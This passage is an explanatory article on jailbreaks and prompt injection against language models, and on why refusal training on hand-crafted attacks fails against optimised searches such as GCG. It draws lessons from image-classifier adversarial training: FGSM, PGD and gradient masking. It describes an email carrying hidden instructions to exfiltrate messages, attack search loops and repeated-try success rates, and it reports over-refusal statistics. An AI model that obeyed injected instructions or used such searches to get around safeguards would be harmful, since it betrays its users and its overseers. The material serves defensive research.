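# Why defences trained on hand-crafted attacks fail against optimised inputs

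## Safety training, attack templates and optimised inputs

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, much of it scraped from the internet and some of it about fraud, weapons and abuse. At this stage, the model will continue a request for such material much as it would continue any other text. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. This training includes examples of attacks, which are harmful requests that somebody has reworded or disguised to get past a refusal.

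Models trained on hand-crafted attacks usually refuse those attacks and many similar ones. They fail far more often when an attacker searches for an input that works against the specific model. Researchers found the same pattern in image classifiers in the 2010s, years before language models needed this kind of protection.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of numbers called an embedding. During training, a number called the loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. The gradient shows how the loss would change if each of the numbers inside the model, called weights, changed slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights repeatedly so that the loss falls. An attacker can use the same mathematics to change the input while keeping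 the weights fixed.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a typical sequence of training stages. First, the model learns to predict the next token of raw internet text. Then it trains on a much smaller set of good example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Finally, people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

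Safety data can enter at every training stage after the first. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) explains the procedure in unusual detail. Annotators did red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults. Each prompt combined a risk category, such as criminal activity, with a style of attack, such as role play, a false premise or deliberate misspelling. The annotator then wrote a safe answer to it. After a few thousand of these pairs, the model had learned the style of the safe answers, and Meta switched to preference training, in which annotators wrote an attack, compared several of the model's answers and chose the safest. Meta used these choices to train a reward model for safety and reused the attack prompts in reinforcement learning. *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes collecting both kinds of data in one session. Annotators scored the candidate answers, which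 gave ranked pairs, and wrote a new answer whenever none was good enough, which gave a fine-tuning example.

Writing attacks by hand is slow, so developers now use machines to produce more of them. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), the creators of WildJailbreak, a widely used dataset, had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven tactics sampled from real users' attacks, then paired each result with a refusal. This produced 82,728 examples, and the dataset also contains 78,710 harmless prompts that look like attacks. The recipe reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows that 49,965 of the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples for the open model Olmo 3 came from WildJailbreak, or about one in forty.

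In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) cut the harmful words out of 2,500 English prompts, translated the remaining text, and refilled the gaps with harmful or harmless terms. This produced 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. Because they are all variations on the original prompts, a million training examples can be based on only a couple of thousand ideas about how to attack.

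They also measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Before the extra training, a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of harmful prompts in a multilingual test whose originals came from a different source. Fine-tuning reduced this to 4.3%, but refusals of the matching harmless prompts rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. A round of preference training then lowered these rates to 2.9% and 19.8%, respectively. The increase in over-refusal may be somewhat smaller than it looks, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. A model that refuses everything would have a perfect safety score, so a refusal rate on attacks means little without the refusal rate on ordinary requests.

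### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what it was trained to refuse. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe it as a transformation *T* that turns a harmful request *P* into a new prompt *T*(*P*). The attack succeeds if a judge, who may be a person or another model, finds that the response fulfils *P*. The judge sees the response and *P* but not *T*(*P*), because the transformation may have made the request unrecognisable.

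In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads while working for the user. Anthropic's system card (a safety and capability report) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives the example of an assistant summarising an email that contains hidden instructions to send out recent internal messages. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and traces it to a basic feature of language models, which receive instructions and data as one stream of text.

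### How people and programs make attacks

Someone who writes an attack by hand starts with an idea about what might get the model to comply, such as a fictional frame or an assumed role, then rewords it until it works. If the wording does not depend on the particular request, it becomes a template that other people can share and use with their own requests. Reusing a template takes little effort, but it also makes the template easy to collect and train against. Xu and colleagues found that most published jailbreak methods still rely on human-guided strategies, which tend to repeat fixed patterns and are therefore easier to detect.

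Attackers produce an optimised input by running a search loop. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop into four steps: propose candidate inputs, score them by how close each comes to the attacker's goal, select the best, and update the method of proposing before repeating. The score might be the probability that the model assigns to a compliant answer. A gradient can suggest which changes would raise that score, but it is harder to use on text than on images because tokens can't be adjusted slightly the way pixels can. The search therefore has to swap whole tokens and check the results. GCG, a token search from 2023, runs 500 rounds of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to produce a 20-token suffix.

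A person writes an attack template based on what they think will work, whereas an optimised input comes from a search whose result depends on the model under attack. The search needs only a score to increase, not a theory of what will persuade the model. If the developer retrains the model, the attacker can run the search again on the new weights.

Attack templates and optimised inputs overlap somewhat. Some programs start from human templates and mutate them automatically. People can also run the optimisation loop themselves, revising an attack according to how the model responds, and Nasr and colleagues count human red-teaming as one version of it. They reported in October 2025 that expert humans still routinely beat automated attacks on language models, whereas simple algorithms had done far better than any person against image classifiers. Templates are therefore weak because they are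 fixed before the defence exists, not because people write them.

### Stating who the attacker is

Judging a defence requires a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they know and what resources they have. The main distinction in knowledge is between white-box attackers, who have the model's weights and can compute gradients, and black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and see outputs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. Some black-box services reveal the probabilities the model gave to each possible token, while others return only text. These probabilities make it much easier to search for a successful attack, because they show when a failed attempt came close.

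Published threat models differ widely in the advantages they give the attacker. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that screen or alter prompts, assumes an attacker who can only send queries, does not know which defence is in place, and uses publicly available prompts. Anthropic's tests for prompt injection let the attacker optimise against the very scenarios in the test and try each one many times. Anthropic calls this deliberately permissive, since real attackers seldom know the target set-up and risk detection with every attempt. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that testers should still get advantages, such as full knowledge of the defence, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers do. Nasr and colleagues are similarly generous with computing power, and hold that a defence should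 not count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

### What a success rate measures

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) defines in two ways. One is the share of all attempts that succeed. The other is the share of target behaviours for which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds, which cannot fall as *N* grows. Both also depend on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted every response without a stock refusal phrase, and 2.7% when a language model graded whether the response was specific and convincing. In many of the supposed successes, the model had only translated the request back into English.

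Developers often measure success rates by static evaluation, which tests a defence on a fixed list of attacks made before it existed. *Olmo 3* (2025), for instance, reports results on 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes. Such lists take little effort to run and make models easy to compare. Adaptive attacks, by contrast, are designed or tuned against the particular defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on two defences that add protective wording around untrusted text. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a search tuned to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

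Even without any tuning, persistence alone can undo a low rate. Suppose each try succeeds with probability 1% and the tries are independent. The chance that 500 tries all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993,

or about 99.3%. Nguyen and colleagues make the same calculation for 90 tries and get roughly 60%. They also ran an experiment close to it. When they put 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2 once each, their grading model counted no successes. When they repeated each request 100 times, unchanged, it counted at least one success for half of them, though some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject.

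Real tries are not independent, so the formula can mislead in either direction. It overstates the danger when targets differ in difficulty. If one request in a hundred always works and the other ninety-nine never do, the average success rate is 1%, but trying the same request 500 times gets the attacker no further than trying it once. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are consistent with this. An automated attacker, tuned on earlier models, had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, with the model's extra safeguards off and its extended reasoning on. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts. Equal and independent tries at that rate would have breached about 27 scenarios, but the attacker breached 13. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern for that older model, with success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63%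 for a hundred. Independent tries would have given about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

The formula understates the danger when the attacker learns. An optimiser uses each failure to choose the next candidate, so its five-hundredth try may be far better than its first, and a success rate measured on first tries does not limit how high the later rate can go. Learning does not always help, however. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a test in which several rounds of adaptive rewriting did no better than repeating the first round. Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while in a graphical interface it succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

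### Average case and worst case

A model's average-case performance is how often it fails on inputs drawn from some source, such as a list of known attacks or a day's ordinary traffic. Its worst-case performance is whether any input that the threat model allows will make it fail. The average is a reasonable guide when the inputs don't depend on the model's weaknesses, but an attacker chooses inputs to exploit those weaknesses and needs only one that works.

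Training on a collection of attacks lowers the average loss on that collection. It does not directly train the model on inputs outside the collection, and even close variants of the training attacks can still succeed. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared different settings of the same attack methods and found that the most successful setting failed on some prompts where others succeeded. A developer who patches against that setting alone may leave those prompts exposed. Similarly, Neuwinger and colleagues found that testing their templates with only one way of filling the gaps missed roughly half of the templates that some other filling could break.

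Refusal training protects against some attacks that were not included in it, or it would be useless outside the laboratory. Image classifiers are the clearest place to start studying when training on some attacks protects against others, because an attacker's changes to an image are easy to measure and limit. Researchers first trained classifiers against FGSM, a one-step attack, and later against PGD, a stronger multi-step attack, under a "min-max" formula that makes the worst case part of the training objective.

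## 2013 to 2018: Image classifiers trained on weak attacks and then on strong ones

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and outputs a score for every possible label. In 2013 two research groups showed that an attacker can make an accurate classifier fail by searching through small changes to those numbers. Over the next five years researchers tried to remove this weakness through training.

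### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a picture *x* that a neural network classified correctly, picked a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the network output *l*:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l.

Here f(x + r) is the network's label for the changed picture, and ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change. An exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network, and the changed pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They called these pictures adversarial examples.

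Random changes did far less damage. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits barely legible. The changes found by the search were about a sixteenth as large and reduced its accuracy to zero.

Developers at the time already distorted training images at random to make networks more robust. Szegedy and colleagues thought this was inefficient because the distortions came from the same distribution throughout training, regardless of the network's current mistakes. They instead kept a pool of adversarial examples and continually replaced part of it with new ones during training. A small digit classifier trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2% of ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained without the pool. They gave no figure for its resistance to attack.

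They also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that a picture made to fool one network often fools another. They trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data and attacked one of them. The other network misclassified only 5.9% of the resulting pictures, but 43% when the researchers enlarged the changes by more than half. Random noise of the same size caused 2.7% errors. An attacker can therefore do some harm by attacking a substitute network, without seeing the target's weights.

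The other discovery came from computer security. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. It was a 2013 conference paper, posted online four years later. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't easily remove them without breaking the file. The attack followed the gradient of the detector's score, one step at a time, and returned the file to the nearest permitted version whenever the total change exceeded a limit. Against linear detectors, which add up weighted keyword counts, five to ten extra keywords were nearly always enough to evade detection.

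Neural networks seemed much harder to fool only because the search was faulty. Far from the boundary between "malicious" and "legitimate", the network's score was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that drew each file towards known legitimate files. This gave the search a direction to follow, and the attack fooled the networks much more often.

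### FGSM and the effect of many small changes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

L is the loss, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values rather than the weights. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry in this gradient and changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

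A linear classifier shows why one step can do so much. Suppose the classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Let every weight have size 0.01, with some positive and some negative, and let the attacker change each number by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. FGSM adds 0.03 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. Every change then raises the score by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, and together they raise it by

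3,072 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.92.

Now suppose the attacker chooses each sign by tossing a coin. About half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The sum of *n* independent steps of equal size is typically about √n steps from zero, which gives

√3,072 × 0.0003 ≈ 55 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.017.

FGSM's gradient-based change moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random change, although both move every pixel by the same amount. Only about 15 in a billion random changes would raise the score by even a tenth as much as FGSM does.

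Training on noise achieves little because the noise hardly changes the score, and therefore the loss, so training has almost nothing to correct. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by training two networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack. FGSM still caused errors on 86.2% of the digits for one network and 90.4% for the other, close to the 89.4% without noise in training.

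Training on a fixed set of harmful changes can also fail, because the classifier may learn to resist only those changes. Suppose the developer of the linear classifier collects 100 of them. Training can adjust the weights so that each change's positive and negative effects on the score cancel out. This places only 100 conditions on 3,072 weights, so the weights can satisfy them all while staying almost as large as before. The attacker's best change still moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the attacker can find it with one new gradient calculation. If training instead uses the worst change for the current weights, cancelling particular changes no longer helps, and the classifier has to shrink its weights or separate the classes by a wider margin.

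Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are largely linear. The arithmetic above holds for a linear model but only partly explains real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the idea directly and reports that networks were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Many small, coordinated changes still add up in a deep network, but the slope at the original picture can be a poor guide to what happens further away. One-step training made that problem much worse.

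### One-step adversarial training and gradient masking

FGSM was fast enough to run during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on clean digits and FGSM versions of them, giving the two losses equal weight and regenerating the FGSM versions as the network changed. The error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Pictures made by attacking the original network, which had not been trained on FGSM images, caused 19.6% errors on the new one, slightly more than pictures made by attacking the new network directly. This was odd because an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who works from a substitute.

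Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found the same oddity on a larger scale in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They examined an Inception v3 network that an earlier team had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to resist a one-step attack. The attack was a variant of FGSM that pushes each picture towards the label with the lowest predicted probability, changing each pixel by at most 16 on a brightness scale of 256. The white-box attack caused errors on 69.6% of pictures for the ordinary network and only 26.6% for the trained one, not far above the 22.0% error rate on clean pictures. But when they ran the same attack on a different, undefended network and gave the altered pictures to the trained network, its error rate rose to 36.3%.

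They traced this to the training objective. One-step training lowers the loss at the particular point the attack reaches, and there are two ways for that loss to become small. The network can become robust, so that the loss is low everywhere within the limit. Or the loss surface can bend sharply near each training picture, so that the slope there no longer points towards the harmful changes. The one-step attack then lands somewhere harmless while the harmful inputs remain:

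L(at the one-step point) ≪ max L(anywhere within the limit).

This is called gradient masking. The defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model. It can happen unintentionally, because training finds weights that lower the loss, and making the attack produce weaker inputs lowers the loss just as well as making the model resist strong ones.

Several measurements supported the diagnosis and showed that training had weakened the attack itself, as well as the network's response to it. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the trained one. The trained network's gradients were larger than before but pointed in unhelpful directions, unlike the gradients that shrank towards zero in the flat regions Biggio and colleagues found. Pictures made by attacking the trained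 network also fooled other networks less often, causing 31.1% errors on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for pictures made on the ordinary Inception v3.

Tramèr and colleagues then found a simple way around the bend. They used half of the permitted change on a random step and the other half on a one-step attack from the new point. This still needed only one gradient calculation, but it raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps caused 58.3% errors, so for this network a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient.

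Adding the random-step attack to training gave little protection against stronger attacks, because it was only slightly stronger than the weak attack used before. A network trained this way on MNIST classified over 90% of digits correctly under the random-step attack, but only 18.0% after 20 steps of the multi-step attack PGD.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Gradient masking is possible because the weights being trained also determine the attack. Ensemble adversarial training reduces this dependence by mixing one-step attacks on the current network with pictures made by attacking several other networks that have already been trained. The weights of those other networks stay fixed, so training can't weaken the attacks computed from them.

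The table gives error rates on ImageNet for three versions of Inception v3. The transferred figure is the worst result from 20 combinations of attack and source network, and the source networks were not used in the ensemble training.

| Test | Ordinary training | One-step training | Ensemble training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean pictures | 22.0% | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| White-box one-step attack | 69.6% | 26.6% | 30.0% |
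| Worst transferred attack | 51.2% | 40.8% | 34.0% |

Ensemble training gave the best protection against transferred attacks, and a larger network trained the same way did even better, with an error rate of 27.0%. But ensemble training gave little protection against an attacker who could compute gradients on the finished network. Tramèr and colleagues report that the random-step and multi-step white-box attacks worked about as well as they had after one-step training.

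Their mathematical guarantee was similarly limited, because it bounded the error under a future transferred attack only if that attack was not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training. A public competition in 2017 showed how much this condition matters. Their network came first among 70 entries in the opening round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% across the submitted attacks. The eventual winner, a different defence, matched that average in the final round, but its accuracy fell as low as 11.8% on some attacks. The entry with the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, applied random changes to each picture before passing it to the released ensemble-trained network.

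### Making the worst case part of training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by stating which changes the network had to withstand, and only then chose an attack to train on. They wrote the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that move no pixel value by more than ε. The inner part, "max over δ in S", is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change δ that makes the loss as high as possible for a given picture and set of weights. E denotes the average over pictures and their correct labels. In the outer part, "min over θ", the developer looks for weights that make this average worst-case loss as low as possible. If the worst-case loss were close to zero for every picture, no change in S could fool the network on any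 of them. Statisticians had studied problems of this form, known as robust optimisation, since the 1940s.

FGSM is a crude answer to the inner problem, since it assumes that the slope at the original picture holds all the way to the edge of S. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_now, y)) ).

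The step size is α, and the projection Π moves a pixel back to the nearest permitted value if a step takes it beyond the limit. Mądry and colleagues started each search from a random point within the limit. For CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a total limit of 8, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. At each update they attacked the current network, then adjusted its weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures.

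#### Danskin's theorem

It isn't obvious that this procedure lowers the worst-case loss. When the weights change, the most harmful δ changes too, so it might seem that the developer has to work out how the attacker will respond to every adjustment. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, shows when this is unnecessary. If the loss is smooth and a single change δ* is the worst, then the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights is simply

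∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y),

with δ* held fixed. At the top of a hill, a small sideways step makes almost no difference to one's height. The attacker's small adjustment of δ* likewise makes almost no difference to the loss, and the developer can ignore it.

A one-number example shows this. Let the loss be 2θδ − δ², with δ anywhere between −10 and 10. For θ = 3, the attacker's best choice is δ = 3, which gives a loss of 9. For any θ in the same range, the worst-case loss is θ², and its slope at θ = 3 is 6. If we hold δ at 3, the slope of the original loss with respect to θ is 2δ, which is also 6. A weak attack that stopped at δ = 1 would give a loss of 5 and a slope of 2, so training on it would underestimate both the worst-case loss and the size of the correction.

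Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate, local maxima. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the second problem means the theorem does not strictly apply, but notes that the method works well in practice against the type of change used in training.

A further problem is that when several changes are equally harmful, lowering the loss at one can raise it at another, which increases the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had inferred that a small step based on any one worst change would always help, but in such cases it may not. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this failure and a 2023 remedy that combines the gradients from several adversarial examples. Danskin's theorem is therefore a good reason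 to try the method, but the evidence that it works comes from experiments. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on freshly attacked pictures fell steadily throughout training.

#### 100,000 restarts

PGD might also have been too weak a search. A neural network's loss has many peaks within S, and if a few were much higher than the rest, PGD would usually miss them and training would not remove them. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several individual test pictures from MNIST and CIFAR10, continuing every run until the loss stopped rising.

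The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the limit, but for any one picture their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks, although the losses were much lower after PGD training. The similar losses suggest that a single run usually finds a change about as harmful as any that gradients can find. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network robust to PGD would also be robust to every other attack that relies only on gradients. They acknowledged that their restarts could not rule out a rare, much higher peak in the loss that gradient searches seldom reach.

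### How the trained networks compared

The clearest comparison comes from Mądry and colleagues, who trained one network design on CIFAR10 in three ways. The table shows the share of 10,000 test pictures that each network classified correctly. Both attacks were white-box, with a perturbation limit of 8.

| Pictures used in training | Clean test | FGSM test | PGD test, 20 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
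| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on pictures attacked with FGSM than on clean ones. This should have aroused suspicion, because FGSM uses the correct label to calculate its change, and the change can leave traces of that label in the picture. Mądry and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to the narrow range of pictures that FGSM produces. PGD fooled the network every time under the same limit.

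The FGSM-trained network still scored 95.0% on a better one-step test, used earlier by Tramèr and colleagues, that adds a small random step before FGSM. This test had exposed gradient masking on ImageNet, but it missed a complete failure on CIFAR10. FGSM training works better when the limit is small enough, because the loss is then close to linear within S and one step lands near the point that PGD would reach.

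The robustness gained from PGD training carried over to attacks not used in training. The CIFAR10 network had 46.8% accuracy under an attack with a different loss function, close to its 45.8% under PGD. On MNIST, the PGD-trained network had 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These accuracies are upper limits on what the networks would achieve against a perfect attacker. The MNIST network scored 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and one starting point, but 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 starting points. On CIFAR10, increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. Stronger attacks still reduced accuracy, but they no longer caused the collapse seen after FGSM training.

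The MNIST result is also less impressive than it looks, because the digits are nearly black and white. Tramèr and colleagues took a network with no adversarial training, rounded every pixel to fully black or fully white before classification, and found that a multi-step white-box attack caused an error rate of at most 11.4%. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their own MNIST network had become a set of brightness thresholds, which have a similar effect. No equally simple defence was available for colour photographs, so the 46% on CIFAR10 is a better measure of the method. It is a large gain over 3.5%, but the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked pictures, and its accuracy on clean pictures was about eight points lower.

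### The 2018 re-test of published defences

Researchers proposed many defences besides PGD training in these years, and most did not last. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, recount how a new attack broke defensive distillation, once the leading defence, within a year. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) carried out the most systematic test in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that reported resistance to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof.

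Seven of the nine defences depended on gradient masking. Adaptive attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, under the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen.

The seven defences blocked gradients in different ways. Some put a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, in front of the classifier. Athalye and colleagues kept the real step when they ran the classifier but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. Other defences altered the picture or the network at random, so a gradient calculated once was wrong the next time. Against these, the team averaged the gradient over many random draws. One such defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and had dismissed a broader one as computationally impossible. Averaging reduced accuracy to 0.0%. An attacker can also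 do without the target's gradients altogether. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a ten-year history of the field, notes that even decision trees, which have no gradients, can be attacked through a substitute model that has them.

The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. One was PGD training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR10 under attack, in line with its original claim. Athalye and colleagues believed that figure because their optimisation attacks succeeded on some pictures, as they should against a network with meaningful gradients, and because Mądry and colleagues had already run the checks that expose masking. In a sound evaluation, attacks with many steps lower accuracy more than single-step attacks, white-box attacks lower it more than transferred ones, and a large enough change fools any classifier. The PGD-trained CIFAR10 network behaves this way. Its accuracy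 was 56.1% under single-step FGSM, 45.8% under PGD, and 64.2% on seven-step PGD pictures transferred from an independently trained copy.

The other surviving defence, cascade adversarial training, came with a much weaker claim. Its designers trained one network, attacked it with a multi-step method, and saved the resulting pictures. They then trained a second network on the saved pictures together with fresh one-step attacks. The second network kept about 15% accuracy at roughly half the usual limit, where PGD training kept over 70%. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the gap does not isolate the effect of using saved attacks. Still, strong attacks on an earlier network were evidently a poor substitute for strong attacks on the current one.

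Thermometer encoding, a defence that converts each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, provides a closer comparison. The encoding blocks ordinary gradients, so its designers built a multi-step attack that could handle the strings. They used this attack for adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against it on CIFAR10. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the designers' attack, then reduced it to 30% with a better one, well below the result of PGD training without the encoding. The designers had attacked the current network at every update, just as Mądry and colleagues had, but the encoding weakened their attack, so the network learned to withstand only weak attacks.

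### What the image experiments established

Adversarial training gives lasting protection against a chosen set of permitted changes when each update uses inputs that a strong search has found within that set, against the current weights. FGSM training attacked the current network at every update but still ended with 0.0% accuracy under PGD, because its one-step search was too weak. Fixed attacks, even if strong at first, let the network change in ways that create new weaknesses.

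The comparison with attack templates for language models is therefore loose. People write templates by hand, but a program calculated the FGSM pictures from the network's own gradients, so they were optimised inputs, though only weakly optimised. The most striking failure of training on them, gradient masking, arose because training could degrade the attack. Training can't degrade a template in that way, because its wording stays the same when the weights change. Templates are more like the fixed stock of changes in the linear example and the saved pictures in cascade training, where a network can learn to handle everything in the collection and remain vulnerable outside it. Only experiments on language models can show how far refusal training on templates generalises.

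The protection also extends only to the set S that the search covered. The CIFAR10 network was trained to withstand changes of up to 8 in each pixel value, so its 46% accuracy applies only to attackers who stay within that limit. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 20 degrees before attacking them, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell to 65%.

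## 2018 to 2026: What adversarial training cost image classifiers and what it left uncovered

PGD training held up in the 2018 re-test of published defences, but it took days where ordinary training took hours, and the resulting networks made more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Over the following years, researchers tried to shorten the training and reduce these mistakes. They also tested the networks on changes that training had not included, such as rotations and artificial fog.

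### The computing cost

Ordinary training needs one backward pass through the network per update to calculate the gradient of the loss. Each PGD step needs another pass of about the same size, so training with k attack steps per update takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD training, about seven times as long. Earlier teams had needed 53 and 128 graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet.

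Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training computes the gradients for the weights and the pixels in a single backward pass, so the pixel gradient takes almost no extra computation. The method uses the weight gradient to update the weights and the pixel gradient to move the attack forward a step.

A single step would make a weak attack, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row and carries the changes to the images over from one repeat to the next. It makes only 1/m as many passes through the data, which keeps the total computation constant. Each attack step uses a gradient from just before the latest weight update, so the attack is always slightly out of date.

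This hardly mattered in practice. With m = 8, free training took 785 minutes. The resulting network classified 46.3% of pictures correctly under a 20-step PGD attack with ten random restarts, compared with 45.5% for the seven-step PGD network. On clean pictures, it was about one percentage point less accurate than the PGD network. The method also made adversarial training practical on ImageNet, since one workstation with four graphics processors could train a network in two days that kept 40% accuracy under PGD. Researchers still use it, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

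### One-step training from a random start

In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to training with FGSM, the one-step attack that had left Mądry and colleagues' network with 0.0% accuracy under PGD. They suspected that free training worked mainly because each attack started from the change left over from the previous one rather than from the clean picture. To test this, they started FGSM from a random point within the limit.

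The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 on the 255-point brightness scale. Every row uses the same network design and the same general techniques for speeding up training. The test was a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM from the clean picture, step 8 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
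| FGSM from a random start, step 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

A random start raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 44%, but too long a step removed the whole gain. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes that a random start helps because it makes the total change shorter on average, and FGSM's assumption of a constant slope is more accurate over short distances.

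The step sizes in the table fit this explanation. FGSM from the clean picture moves every pixel by the full 8. With a random start, each pixel begins at a random offset between −8 and 8 from its clean value. If the attack then adds 10, the pixel reaches the limit only if it started above −2, which happens 62.5% of the time. Otherwise it ends between 2 and 8. If the attack adds 16, the pixel reaches the limit wherever it started, so the total change is as large as it was without the random start.

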